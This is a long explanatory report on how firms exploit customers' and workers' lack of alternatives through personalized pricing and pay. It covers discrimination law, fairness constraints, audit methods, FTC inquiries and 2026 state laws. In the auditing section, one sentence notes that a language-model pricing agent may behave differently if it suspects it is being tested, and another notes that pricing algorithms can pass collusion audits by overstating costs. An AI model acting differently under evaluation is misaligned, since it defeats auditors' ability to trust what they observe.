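In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general over its lending models. One of the models used the average default rate at each applicant's college. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or to get worse terms, and that the company had not tested its models for such effects.

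The case was about risk, not poor outside options. A college's default rate helps predict whether its graduates will repay, but using it counts other people's defaults against an applicant. If Black applicants tend to come from colleges with higher default rates than white applicants who are equally likely to repay, the input fails the test that Bartlett and colleagues propose. A state could bring the same kind of claim over a score that predicts who will not shop around, and the lender would find it harder to defend that score as a measure of risk.

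California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers nearly all businesses, including the shops and apps that federal law barely covers. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court used it to strike down "Ladies' Day" discounts at car washes. *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018) concerned a dating app that charged people aged 30 and over about $20 a month for a premium service and younger people $10 or $15. Tinder argued that its market research showed younger users were "more budget constrained". A state appeals court let the lawsuit proceed because many people over 30 are short of money too. Even a reasonable guess about a group's willingness to pay was not enough to justify charging by age.

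California's Unruh Act doesn't prohibit discrimination based on poverty, and it generally applies only to intentional discrimination. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991), low-income women challenged a landlord who accepted only tenants with incomes of at least three times the rent. The state's Supreme Court ruled against them on both points. New York and California also ban charging more for products marketed to women, a practice often called the "pink tax", but these laws address pricing based on sex and don't stop sellers from charging people more because they have few alternatives.

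### Indirect discrimination in Europe

Disparate impact is called "indirect discrimination" in EU and UK law, where it applies more widely, to most goods and services as well as jobs. It can therefore apply to grocery prices. A neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. For goods and services, EU law covers only race and sex discrimination, while Britain's Equality Act 2010 also covers disability, religion, sexual orientation and, with exceptions, age. None of these laws makes having few alternatives a protected characteristic.

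European courts have also heard the market defense. In *Enderby* (1993), a British health authority paid speech therapists, nearly all of them women, less than pharmacists. The EU's highest court accepted that a shortage of pharmacists could justify the difference, but only the part that the shortage explained. Two years later, Britain's highest court ruled against a council that had cut the pay of its school-meals staff, almost all women, to compete with a contractor that paid women less. British courts have held that an employer can't justify indirect discrimination by cost savings alone, which weakens the argument that extra profit is a business necessity.

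### What a parity rule would do

A regulator could require a firm to offer protected groups the same prices. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (Strack and Yang, 2025) works out how a seller would respond if it had no competitors and knew exactly what each customer would pay. Among customers who cost the same to serve, two protected groups must face the same distribution of prices. If a tenth of one group sees a price of $7, a tenth of the other must too.

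The seller can maximize profit by pairing each customer in one group with a customer in the other and quoting both the same price. For each pair, it charges either the lower of the two values and sells to both, or the higher value and sells to one. When the groups are the same size and the product costs nothing to supply, it sells to both if the lower value is at least half the higher one.

Suppose three customers in group L value a product at $1, $5 and $7, and three in group H value it at $4, $8 and $12. The seller does best to pair $1 with $12, $5 with $4, and $7 with $8. It charges the first pair $12, the second $4 and the third $7. The table compares this with other rules:

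| Rule | Prices for L (values 1, 5, 7) | Prices for H (values 4, 8, 12) | Profit | L's gain | H's gain | Customers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1, 5, 7 | 4, 8, 12 | $37 | $0 | $0 | 6 |
| Same prices offered to each group | 12, 4, 7 | 4, 7, 12 | $34 | $1 | $1 | 5 |
| Same purchases and prices paid | 1, 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7 | $26 | $0 | $11 | 6 |
| One price for everybody | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | $21 | $0 | $6 | 3 |

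The second row shows how a seller can satisfy the rule while giving up little profit. The seller quotes $12 to a customer who would pay at most $1. This loses a sale worth $1 but allows the seller to charge $12 to someone in the other group. An inspector who compared only the prices offered would see no difference between the two groups.

Strack and Yang prove that this pattern holds generally. Customers with intermediate values keep some of the gains, those with high values pay the most they are willing to, and some with low values no longer buy. The seller always keeps more than half of the possible gains from trade. If group H's gains are 40 percent larger than group L's, the seller keeps at least 77 percent. In an example with equal-sized groups and no costs, the seller keeps at least 95 percent, compared with less than 40 percent when it must charge everyone the same price.

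The rule doesn't reliably favor the disadvantaged group. A group's average gain falls as its share of the market grows, because the seller has more reason to fit its prices to that group. The gain also depends on the distribution of values, so either group can gain more.

A stricter rule would require the two groups to buy equally often and pay the same prices, as in the table's third row. This hurts group L and helps group H. Strack and Yang point out that H may be either the richer group or the one with worse outside options. If prices vary mainly because some people have more money, the stricter rule helps the rich and takes away what poorer customers would have gained. If prices vary mainly because some people have worse outside options, the rule helps those people. A regulator would need to know why one group pays more before choosing between the two rules. Requiring equal average gains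 would be no safer, since a seller could comply by leaving both groups with nothing.

Matching price distributions also raises a difficulty under US law. The seller has to use each customer's group to set prices, so two people who would pay the same amount can get different prices because they belong to different groups. That is disparate treatment of individuals, adopted to avoid disparate impact on a group. The Justice Department makes a similar objection to the EEOC's guidelines, which it says push employers into race-based decisions. Lenders also face a practical obstacle, because outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally forbid them to ask applicants their race. A single price avoids both problems, but in the example it shuts out half the customers.

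### Where to put the constraint

Real sellers have to estimate demand before they set prices, so they could apply a fairness constraint at either stage. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) compares the two options using a simple model in which each group's purchases fall linearly as the price rises.

Suppose a product costs $2, and each group would take 100 units if it were free. One group buys 10 fewer units for each extra dollar, and the captive group buys only 5 fewer. The most profitable prices are $6 and $11. Now suppose a regulator tells the seller to narrow the $5 gap to $4:

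| Where the seller applies the constraint | Price for the responsive group | Price for the captive group | Profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $6.00 | $11.00 | $565 | $283 |
| When setting prices | $6.33 | $10.33 | $562 | $301 |
| When estimating demand | $6.08 | $10.08 | $561 | $323 |

When the seller applies the price-parity constraint while setting prices, it narrows the price gap in the least costly way, which includes raising the responsive group's price. When it applies the constraint during estimation, it changes its estimates of how customers respond as little as the data allow. A small change to the captive group's estimate moves that group's price a lot, so nearly all the adjustment comes from cutting that price. The example assumes past prices were similar for both groups. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that under roughly these conditions, a small amount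 of price parity benefits customers more if the seller imposes it during estimation than while setting prices.

The result reverses when the constraint is on how much each group buys. Customers then do better if the seller imposes the constraint when setting prices. But equal purchases are a strange goal when one group is captive, because the seller could move toward parity by charging that group even more. At the original prices, the captive group buys 45 units and the other group buys 40.

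Machine-learning researchers often aim for a different kind of fairness, in which a model's predictions are equally accurate for each group. Elmachtoub and colleagues found that a seller can meet this standard in two ways, which have opposite effects on customers. If the seller chose between them at random, a small amount of this kind of fairness would make customers worse off on average. Aiming instead to help whichever group is worst off gives the same prices at either stage and can raise both profit and customers' gains.

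They also tried the constraints on data about vaccination against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection, with customers split into two groups by income. When the goal was to bring the groups' vaccination rates closer together, applying the constraint at the pricing stage was better for both the seller and customers. For the other kinds of fairness they tested, neither stage was clearly better, and regulators would have to choose between higher profits and larger gains for customers.

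## How to detect it

To show that a firm profits from people's lack of alternatives, an investigator has to find that its offers get worse as a person's outside option gets worse, while the cost of serving them, the value of their work and their risk stay the same. A difference in price or pay isn't enough on its own, because it could be due to differences in cost, value or risk.

In the earlier wage example, keep the task, its value of 24, the place and the time the same, and lower a worker's outside option from 16 to 8. The offer falls from 20 to 16, and only the worse outside option can explain the fall of 4. Dividing the two changes gives a measure of how strongly the firm responds:

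**sensitivity = change in offer / change in outside option = 4/8 = 0.5**

The sensitivity is 1 for a firm that pays each person their reservation wage and 0 for a firm that posts one wage for everybody. The posted wage may still be low because the town has few other jobs, and an investigator would have to compare towns to catch that. A firm whose only clue is the proxy that is right 80 percent of the time offers group A an average of 18.36 and group B 17.19, so its sensitivity is about 0.15.

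Investigators who can't control these conditions have to compare people as they find them. Suppose the firm splits the gains evenly with four workers:

| Worker | Value of the task | Outside option | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| Ben | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Cara | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Dan | 32 | 8 | 20 |

Ben and Cara both earn 4 less than Ana. With Ana's outside option, Ben would earn as much as she does, but Cara would earn only 18, so her outside option explains just half of her gap. Dan earns the same as Ana but would earn 24 with her outside option. Comparing pay alone can therefore overstate the exploitation, as it does for Cara, or miss it, as it does for Dan.

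Price differences also need careful interpretation, because they can have ordinary causes. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) lists several, including local supply and demand, regional taxes and, for insurance and credit, the customer's risk. Even a clear positive result would establish only the second step of the moral argument set out earlier, that the seller sets its terms because the buyer is stuck. It wouldn't show what fair terms would have been.

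### Matched accounts

Outsiders can rarely change a real person's alternatives, but they can create accounts that differ in one respect and request the same offer at the same time. Hannak and colleagues did this on 16 shopping and travel sites in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014). They had 300 real people run searches and simultaneously ran each search from control browsers with no history. Any difference between two identical controls had to be noise, so the researchers looked for people whose results differed from the controls by more than the controls differed from each other. They then used fake accounts to find out which features mattered.

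Nine sites showed some personalization. Cheaptickets and Orbitz gave logged-in members lower prices on some hotels. Expedia and Hotels.com steered some users toward more expensive hotels, but had apparently assigned those users to test groups at random.

Chen, Mislove and Wilson studied Uber in 2015 by running 43 copies of its passenger app across parts of Manhattan and San Francisco. Surge prices depended on the area and changed every five minutes, but some copies briefly showed a different surge price from others in the same area. A bug that sent some users out-of-date prices caused these differences, which looked like personalization.

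Fake accounts that follow a script imitate people poorly. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, replaced the scripts with language-model agents. They ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days in November 2024. Each account had one of 14 personas, and a language model decided which posts that persona would like and whom it would follow. Accounts with the same persona had the same instructions, but some displayed a different age, gender or location. If X systematically showed those accounts different posts, it was responding to the displayed trait and not to a difference in instructions.

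Changing a trait made almost no difference on average across all the personas. For individual personas, it had a statistically significant effect about twice as often as expected by chance, sometimes in opposite directions. An audit of prices could miss exploitation in the same way. Suppose a store charges poor shoppers with no other store nearby $2 more than rich shoppers, and charges an equal number of poor shoppers who do have another store nearby $2 less. A comparison of the average prices paid by rich and poor shoppers would find no difference.

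Morosini and colleagues keep behavior fixed, but a pricing system learns about outside options largely from behavior. To use their method on prices, auditors would also have to run tests that keep the displayed traits fixed and vary the behavior, which could get expensive. Some accounts would often leave without buying, and others would always buy.

Fake accounts also carry legal risks. Morosini and colleagues cite a US court decision that they say allows researchers to violate a platform's terms of service, but *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) identifies fraud law as another obstacle.

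### False alarms and misses

Four things commonly mislead auditors, and each can do so in either direction:

| | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A remote customer pays more because delivery costs more | All the test accounts use one address, but the seller charges more at isolated stores |
| Timing | Demand rises between two requests | Offers get worse only after months of acceptances, but the test lasts a week |
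| Random testing | Two accounts land in different test groups | Random changes drown out a small effect |
| Proxies | Late-night orders cost more to deliver, and people with few alternatives place more of them | The auditor varies income, but the system responds to the time of day |

Random price testing has long confused people. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite a BBC story from September 2000 headlined *Amazon's old customers 'pay more'*. Later that month, Amazon issued a statement about what it called random price testing.

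If drivers compare offers on two phones ten times, and chance decides each comparison independently, the same phone will get the worse offer all ten times with probability 1 in 512. But a firm may keep an account in the same test group for weeks, so a single random assignment could give one phone the worse offer every time. To rule that out, auditors need to test more accounts rather than repeat the comparison with the same two.

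Auditors may need many accounts. Suppose offers vary randomly with a standard deviation of $3, and having no alternative lowers an offer by 50 cents. An auditor would need about 560 accounts with good alternatives and 560 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Instacart tests described earlier had 193 usable participants in all.

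### Records from workers

Fake accounts can't complete trips, so outside evidence on pay comes mostly from workers who pool their records. *FairFare* describes a tool that researchers built with a Colorado union of ride-hailing drivers. Members had reported misleading bonus offers, but an offer usually disappears after 15 to 30 seconds and often arrives while the driver is on the road. Taking a screenshot of every offer would have been laborious and dangerous. The researchers and the union agreed to measure the platforms' share of the fare instead, which they could calculate from completed trips.

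Records of completed trips leave out the offers that drivers refused, and researchers would need those offers to distinguish between the two explanations of Kala's findings. Some drivers already use apps such as Mystro and Maxymo to filter trips or calculate rates. An app that reads offers as they arrive could presumably also save them.

*FairFare* notes that platforms have not always complied with data protection requests like those used in the study by Binns and colleagues, and that when they didn't, drivers had little legal recourse.

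Pooled records are better for measuring what happens to drivers as a group. *FairFare* reports that, according to organizers, its tool helped shape and pass a 2024 Colorado bill requiring platforms to disclose more. Rideshare Drivers United collected records of 12,000 rides from 55 California drivers and calculated that they earned only $6.20 an hour after expenses. That figure doesn't show whether drivers with fewer alternatives got worse offers.

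### Testing the system from inside

Someone with full access to a pricing system can come much closer to the ideal test:

1. Read the objective, to see what the system tries to raise.
2. List the features it uses, including scores that other software calculates.
3. Read the experiment logs, to see which offers the firm varied at random and what it did with the results.
4. Take real people's records, change one feature at a time, and see how the offers change.
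5. Repeat this for every decision that affects pay, including who gets which job.

The first two steps mainly show what a system could do. A profit-maximizing system that receives only the length of a trip can't single out any driver. A system that also receives each driver's past refusals could, but the firm might use that history only to avoid sending drivers trips they dislike.

Auditors can use experiment logs to exclude differences in offers that come from random tests. They can also use the random offers to estimate which workers tend to accept low pay, then check whether the firm later made lower offers to those workers.

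Changing one feature at a time can mislead an auditor. The earlier system, for example, has no record of a worker's group but remembers whether they accepted 17. Changing the worker's group in the firm's other files doesn't affect the offer, but changing "refused 17" to "accepted 17" lowers it from 20 to 17. In a real system, dozens of features may carry the same information, so changing any one of them might barely affect the offer. It is safer to simultaneously change every feature that would change if the person lost their alternatives.

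The firm's own cost figures can also be wrong. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes a way to audit pricing software for collusion, and shows that an algorithm can pass by overstating its costs. The same trick would work here. Suppose a product costs $10 to supply, and a seller charges $20 to captive customers with an elasticity of 2. If the seller claims a cost of $16, the price rule gives the same $20 for customers with an elasticity of 5, so the price looks much less exploitative. Auditors therefore need evidence of costs from outside the pricing system, such as invoices.

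For a language-model agent, the feature to change may be a sentence, such as a customer's statement that two plumbers have turned them down. But as in the simulated-business tests, the agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested.

### Why a list of inputs is not enough

Firms may be willing to disclose what data they use but not how they use it. Gillis's objection to input checks, the "input fallacy" mentioned earlier, starts with the origins of fair-lending law, which developed around human loan officers. Keeping race out of their files might prevent some discrimination. But a machine-learning model can combine hundreds of features, and removing race and its most obvious proxies doesn't reliably narrow the gap in prices.

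Gillis and the economist Jann Spiess showed a related problem with simulated lenders, using mortgage data from Boston. They fitted the same kind of model to several random samples of borrowers. The models selected different features but made similar predictions overall. An inspector who compared the lists of features would have thought the lenders had quite different policies.

A grocer's system that uses the distance to the nearest rival store might be estimating local costs or identifying customers who can't go elsewhere. Excluding distance from the inputs wouldn't rule out the second, because other features can act as proxies for distance.

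Gillis proposes that regulators test outcomes instead, by running a lender's pricing rule on a set of borrowers and comparing the prices that similar people get. To test for exploitation of outside options, the set would need to include people who cost the same to serve but have different alternatives. Regulators would have to decide who counts as similar, and the results could depend on the people they chose. They should also check who accepts each offer, because a seller can make its offers look equal by quoting high prices to people who will never pay them, as Strack and Yang's example showed.

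### What the FTC has obtained

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools or advice to provide information for a study. In January 2025 its staff published initial findings based on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, Bloomreach, PROS and Revionics (FTC, 2025). Together the six had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing retailers and online casinos. Several claimed their products increased clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent or margins by 1 to 4 percent.

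These are suppliers' claims about their own products, and a margin can rise from lower costs as well as higher prices. The staff had not yet worked out the effects on prices generally. Some of the companies also objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices.

The FTC staff's closest examples of exploiting poor alternatives were hypothetical. In one, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway. In another, a retailer notices that someone has chosen fast delivery for infant formula and infers that a rushed parent may care less about the price. The staff did not report that any particular company had done either. The FTC's rules for such studies required them to combine or anonymize information to protect trade secrets, so their findings are hard for outsiders to check.

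Andrew Ferguson's *Dissenting Statement* (2025), written when he was an FTC commissioner, criticized the agency for rushing out findings after receiving documents for a couple of months. He became chair days later. Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025) reports that the FTC then ended a public consultation due to run until April. Smalley's *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (2026) reports that Ferguson also closed the study without releasing its full findings.

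The nine-company study that the FTC (2026) announced on October 28 covers companies that set prices themselves: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. Smalley quotes the agency as saying it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions from the 2024 study" because it had questioned middlemen.

Ferguson wants to know whether firms use personal data to find the lowest pay an individual worker will accept, which is very close to asking whether they exploit poor outside options. James reports that the FTC suspects pay formulas may use a driver's phone activity and history of accepting offers.

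If the companies received their orders on the day of the announcement, their answers are due on December 12, 2026. As of early December, none appears to have published its answer. The FTC has asked for the "inputs, tools and procedures" behind prices and pay. If Gillis is right, those alone won't show who gets worse terms. The FTC would also need records of individual offers, including refused ones, and preferably the experiment logs.

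The House Oversight Committee (2026) is also investigating, and in March 2026 it wrote to Instacart, Uber, Lyft, Expedia and Booking Holdings. It has since said that several of the companies it approached own patents on technology that tracks consumers' behavior. A patent shows that a company has considered a technology, but it doesn't show that the company uses the technology to set prices.

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objects that the FTC has no evidence of "a widespread problem warranting economy-wide enforcement policy", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026). The FTC concedes in its proposed policy statement that the extent of personalized pricing "is not well understood". The public evidence is thin, but it would be thin even if the practice were common, because the companies hold most of the records.

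### Measuring the outside option

Even without trade secrecy, investigators would lack data on people's outside options, because hardly any firm records them. A ride-hailing company's files contain the length and price of each trip, but not what else the driver could have done with that time.

Researchers can use stand-ins for outside options, such as the distance to a rival store, whether a driver also works for another app, or Caldwell and Danieli's index of job options. All of these contain errors, which usually make the effect look smaller. Suppose an auditor sorts the 200 workers in the wage example into groups A and B using a measure that is right 70 percent of the time. The 100 workers labeled A include 30 who belong in B, so the average offer for everyone labeled A is 18.80. The average for those labeled B is 17.20. The auditor finds a gap of 1.60 when the true gap is 4.

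People's beliefs about their options also complicate the measurement. An auditor who measured only actual options would wrongly treat the German employees who underestimated their pay elsewhere as hard to exploit.

The best evidence may come from events that change some people's alternatives and little else. Suppose a city has two ride-hailing apps, and one stops accepting cars more than ten years old. Drivers with older cars lose an alternative, but their trips are worth as much to the other app as before. Suppose the other app's average offer for similar trips then falls from $12.00 to $11.40 for these drivers and to $11.90 for drivers with newer cars.

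Difference-in-differences, the method Kala used, estimates the effect of losing the alternative as the extra fall of 50 cents. The comparison would miss the effect if it ended too soon, because the app might need weeks of new acceptances to learn that these drivers had become less likely to refuse.

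## Rules that limit it

A law can change what an optimizer offers in four ways. It can limit the data the system uses to predict who will accept, require the same offer for everyone, forbid some offers, or improve people's alternatives so they refuse bad offers more often.

These do quite different things to groups A and B in the earlier wage example:

| Rule | Wage for A | Wage for B | Hired from A and B | Firm's profit | Workers' gain |
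|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 | 40 and 80 | 800 | 400 |
| Same wage for everybody | 18 | 18 | 20 and 100 | 720 | 520 |
| Floor of 18 | 20 | 18 | 40 and 100 | 760 | 580 |
| Floor of 22 | 22 | 22 | 60 and 100 | 320 | 1,080 |

A ban on personalization moves both groups to 18, so B gains 2 and A loses 2. A wage floor of 18 gives B the same raise and leaves A at 20, which was already the most profitable offer to that group. Under the floor, the firm hires 20 more people and earns more than under the ban. But legislators can ban personalization without knowing anything about wages, while a floor works this well only if someone sets it at the right level for the job.

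A limit on data has the same effect as a ban only if it removes every useful feature. If a decent proxy remains, the firm can still offer less to people who probably belong to B.

### Personal data and grocery prices

US lawmakers mostly chose limits on data in 2026, and several applied them only to groceries. None of these measures covers pay:

| Measure | Whose prices | Discounts it allows | Status |
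|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Large food stores and grocery delivery services | Promotions, loyalty programs, offers to keep customers | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and food delivery services | Discounts on posted terms, loyalty programs, offers to keep service customers | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| New Jersey | Sellers of groceries and household goods | Discounts on public terms, opt-in loyalty programs | Takes effect August 1, 2027 |
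| Seattle | Large grocers | Coupons, open discounts for groups such as seniors | Signed October 5, 2026 |
| New York City | Businesses generally | Genuine discounts, loyalty programs | Passed by the council November 12, 2026 |
| New York State | Businesses generally, with exceptions | Genuine discounts | Passed by the legislature June 4, 2026 |

Maryland's law is the narrowest. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), it bars stores of at least 15,000 square feet from using personal data to set a higher price for food that is exempt from sales tax. The law doesn't apply if the customer consents to provide data in exchange for a price. A store might seek that consent when people sign up for its app.

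The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026) covers most retail goods. It also requires other businesses that use personal data to raise online prices to display the notice "This price was increased by a price setting device using your personal data". The act exempts insurers and banks from both the retail provision and the notice requirement.

New Jersey's legislators narrowed a broader bill to groceries and related household goods, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting 'Surveillance' Pricing for Groceries* (2026). The law also puts a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels, which let stores change prices quickly.

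Seattle's council voted 7–2 for its grocery pricing measure (KIRO 7, *City of Seattle votes to ban grocery retailers from using personal data*, 2026). Grocers may no longer use certain data, including employment status, browsing history and conversations with chatbots (Lynch, *Seattle Mayor Wilson signs first-of-its-kind grocery pricing law*, 2026). Employment status is close to a direct measure of a person's outside option.

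New York's two measures reach furthest. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) says the state bill would ban individual prices based on data such as income, purchase history or real-time location. Companies could still vary prices with demand if they disclose that they do so. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to act on the bill, and had not signed it by mid-November. Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026) reports that supporters fear she will weaken it through a New York procedure for amending passed bills.

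The city council passed its own ban 44–5. It cited a whistleblower who said a large ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Smalley names neither the whistleblower nor the company, and Uber has denied charging people this way.

In 2022, Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit by California prosecutors, who alleged that customers in its parking lots saw lower prices than those inside its stores. People who have already walked in are less likely to shop elsewhere, so the alleged practice would charge more to customers with worse alternatives. Connecticut's ban could apply to this practice if the product were a television, but Maryland's and New Jersey's could not.

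The laws also differ in who can enforce them and how. New Jersey allows private lawsuits, as EPIC's *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban with Private Right of Action* (2026) reports. Connecticut leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Maryland's attorney general must give a seller 45 days to fix a violation and can't bring a case if the seller fixes it, so a seller risks little by waiting to comply until someone notices. New York's legislators removed a right to sue from their bill before passing it, and the American Economic Liberties Project's *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026) asks Hochul to restore that right.

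### Discounts, places and times

All of these measures allow discounts, and giving some customers a discount can have the same result as charging the others extra. The earlier seller, whose most profitable prices were $6 for responsive customers and $11 for captive ones, could advertise a price of $11 and take $5 off for the responsive group. Nobody would pay more than the advertised price, but each group would pay the same as before.

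In Chain Store Age's *Connecticut governor signs bill regulate surveillance pricing*, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports warns that businesses may think the Connecticut law permits this. The law does require retailers to post the terms of many discounts and honor them for everyone who qualifies. Consumer Reports wants the legislature to tighten the exemptions and let consumers sue.

New Jersey's law excludes discounts from a fictitious price. That exclusion would apply to a store that advertised $11 but never sold at that price, but in the example captive customers do pay $11. Loyalty programs may also give individual shoppers coupons based on their purchases. An earlier version of the New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) required the same benefits for all members. A late amendment required only the same terms and conditions, so a program might offer everyone "personal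 savings" and give the largest to members who had started to shop elsewhere.

Exemptions for offers meant to retain customers are the biggest gap in these rules for people with poor alternatives. Maryland exempts such offers, and Connecticut exempts them for services. Stores make these offers to customers who might leave, so a housebound customer with only one possible supplier is unlikely to get one.

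Sellers can still set prices by place and time. Maryland explicitly allows different prices where supply or demand differs between locations. The grocer in the earlier example, which raised its cereal price only at the store with no rival nearby, would break none of these rules because it used no personal data.

Researchers have had little time to study the effects. GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores* reports that experts disagree about whether Seattle's ban will save shoppers money. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, says the state's law could end some loyalty programs and coupons. If it does, shoppers who compare prices would probably lose the most, as group A does in the wage example.

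### Colorado's attempt to cover wages

In May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly passed a much broader bill, *House Bill 26-1210* (2026), which would have banned individualized prices and wages based on "surveillance data", which firms obtain by observing people or drawing inferences about them. The bill covered contractors as well as private-sector employees. It also counted task assignments as part of a wage if they directly affected earnings, so a platform could not have escaped the ban by paying every driver the same rates and sending the worst trips to drivers who accept anything.

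Employers could still have paid individuals differently for seniority or performance, provided they disclosed what data they used and how. In the wage example, the firm could have rewarded faster workers in either group but could not have paid group B less for having few alternatives. Platforms would have tested this exemption. A delivery company might argue that refusing orders is poor performance, but it also needs the record of refusals to estimate the lowest pay a worker will accept.

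The bill required firms to prove that they qualified for these exemptions, which matters because firms hold most of the evidence. The ban did not cover licensed lenders' credit decisions or many actions by insurers, so it would have done little for borrowers who pay more because they don't shop around.

Governor Jared Polis vetoed HB 26-1210, Colorado's bill to ban surveillance prices and wages, on June 2. *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (Colorado Newsline, 2026) quotes his objection that it "would punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices." He favored a law against charging a targeted consumer an unfair, significantly higher price. In *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis*, Richards (2026) had asked for the veto on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, arguing that the bill would threaten discounts for price-sensitive consumers, leave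 businesses unsure what was legal, and encourage abusive lawsuits.

EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) replies that the bill carefully exempted a long list of discounts, including student and senior rates, loyalty programs, refunds, financial aid for hospital patients, and offers to customers who ask to cancel.

Polis was right that the list had limits. A firm could not have used software to predict who wouldn't otherwise buy and privately offered those people a lower price. But the loss of some discounts doesn't show that consumers as a whole would be worse off. At ZipRecruiter, personalized prices would have been lower for most customers but left customers worse off in total. Polis's alternative also needs a definition of "higher", because a captive customer who pays an advertised price of $11 has not paid more than the advertised price.

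The reasons Colorado Newsline quotes barely address wages. One could make a similar argument about pay, since a ban would lower group A's wage from 20 to 18, but it is a weaker argument for protecting people with little money because group A has the better alternatives.

### European and Chinese rules

European law relies more on disclosure. Since 2022, online sellers in the EU have had to tell consumers when they personalize a price by automated means. The EU's new consumer credit directive requires lenders to do the same for personalized loan offers from November 20, 2026. Such a notice may prompt a borrower to ask another lender, so it mainly helps people who have alternatives and hadn't thought to use them. It doesn't help a borrower whom every other lender has refused.

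The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026, goes further for gig workers. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data when they are off duty, or use personal data to infer things like their migration status. The last ban is relevant to outside options because a migrant whose visa limits their choice of jobs may accept worse pay. But the directive's list of forbidden data doesn't include which offers a worker has accepted, so a platform could still run the learning loop described earlier. The platform must tell workers the main parameters its automated systems use, including those that affect pay.

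The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning exploitation itself. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting their behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because an effect is enough, a firm can't defend itself by arguing that nobody intended the result.

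The other conditions are harder to meet. A nurse who accepts 16 because the only other hospital is too far away is choosing sensibly, so it is hard to say that the offer distorted her behavior. A clearer example, from the European Commission's guidelines, is software that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in desperate financial trouble. The article therefore seems better suited to manipulation than to ordinary low offers.

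In China, where people call the practice "using big data to kill regulars", the rules address prices directly. A 2021 privacy law forbids automated decisions that set unreasonably different prices for different people. Consumer regulations in force since July 2024 forbid sellers from charging different prices for the same product under the same conditions without consumers' knowledge. Platform-pricing rules that took effect in April 2026 apply this principle to prices based on what people are willing or able to pay. The reach of these rules depends largely on what counts as "the same conditions", since a seller might argue that new and regular customers buy under different ones.

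### The same price for old and new customers

Since January 2022, home and car insurers in Britain may not charge a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one who bought through the same channel. The rule restricts prices without limiting the data insurers can use. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers, had found that 6 million customers were paying high or very high prices in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average price for their risk.

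Suppose a policy costs an insurer £300 a year. Half its customers are new and pay £240, and the other half are renewing and pay £360. If competition keeps its average profit at zero, the rule leads to a single price of £300. People who never compare prices save £60, and people who switch every year pay £60 more.

The rule may also weaken competition between insurers. If this insurer has 10,000 customers, half of them new, cutting the price for new customers by £10 used to cost it £50,000 a year in revenue, before counting any extra customers the cut attracted. Now it must give renewing customers the same cut, which brings the cost to £100,000. Insurers then have less reason to cut prices to win new customers, and the single price could settle above £300.

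The FCA forecast that its package of reforms, which also made it easier to stop automatic renewal, would save consumers £4.2 billion over ten years. Simply comparing premiums before and after the reforms can't test this forecast, because repair costs pushed up car premiums steeply in 2023.

Insurers may still charge a renewing customer less than a new one, so a customer who threatens to leave can get a discount that a loyal customer doesn't. But the rule limits how much insurers can charge people who renew without haggling. If Allstate quoted new customers the price its model calculated from their risk, a similar rule would have stopped it from charging renewing customers more than that.

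### Pay floors

A wage floor above the going rate reduces employment in a competitive labor market but can increase it under monopsony. The firm in the wage example employs 80 workers from group B at a wage of 16. To attract ten more, it would have to offer 17 and also pay the first 80 an extra 1 each. The new workers would bring in 70 after their own wages, but the raise for the others would cost 80, so the firm doesn't hire them.

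A floor of 18 removes this calculation. Each extra worker now costs the firm 18 and brings in 24, so it hires all 100. Employment rises with the floor until it reaches 24, when 180 people work and the firm earns nothing. Above 24 it hires nobody. Real jobs differ in value, so a rising floor would end the least valuable ones first. A firm with fixed costs would close before its profit reached zero.

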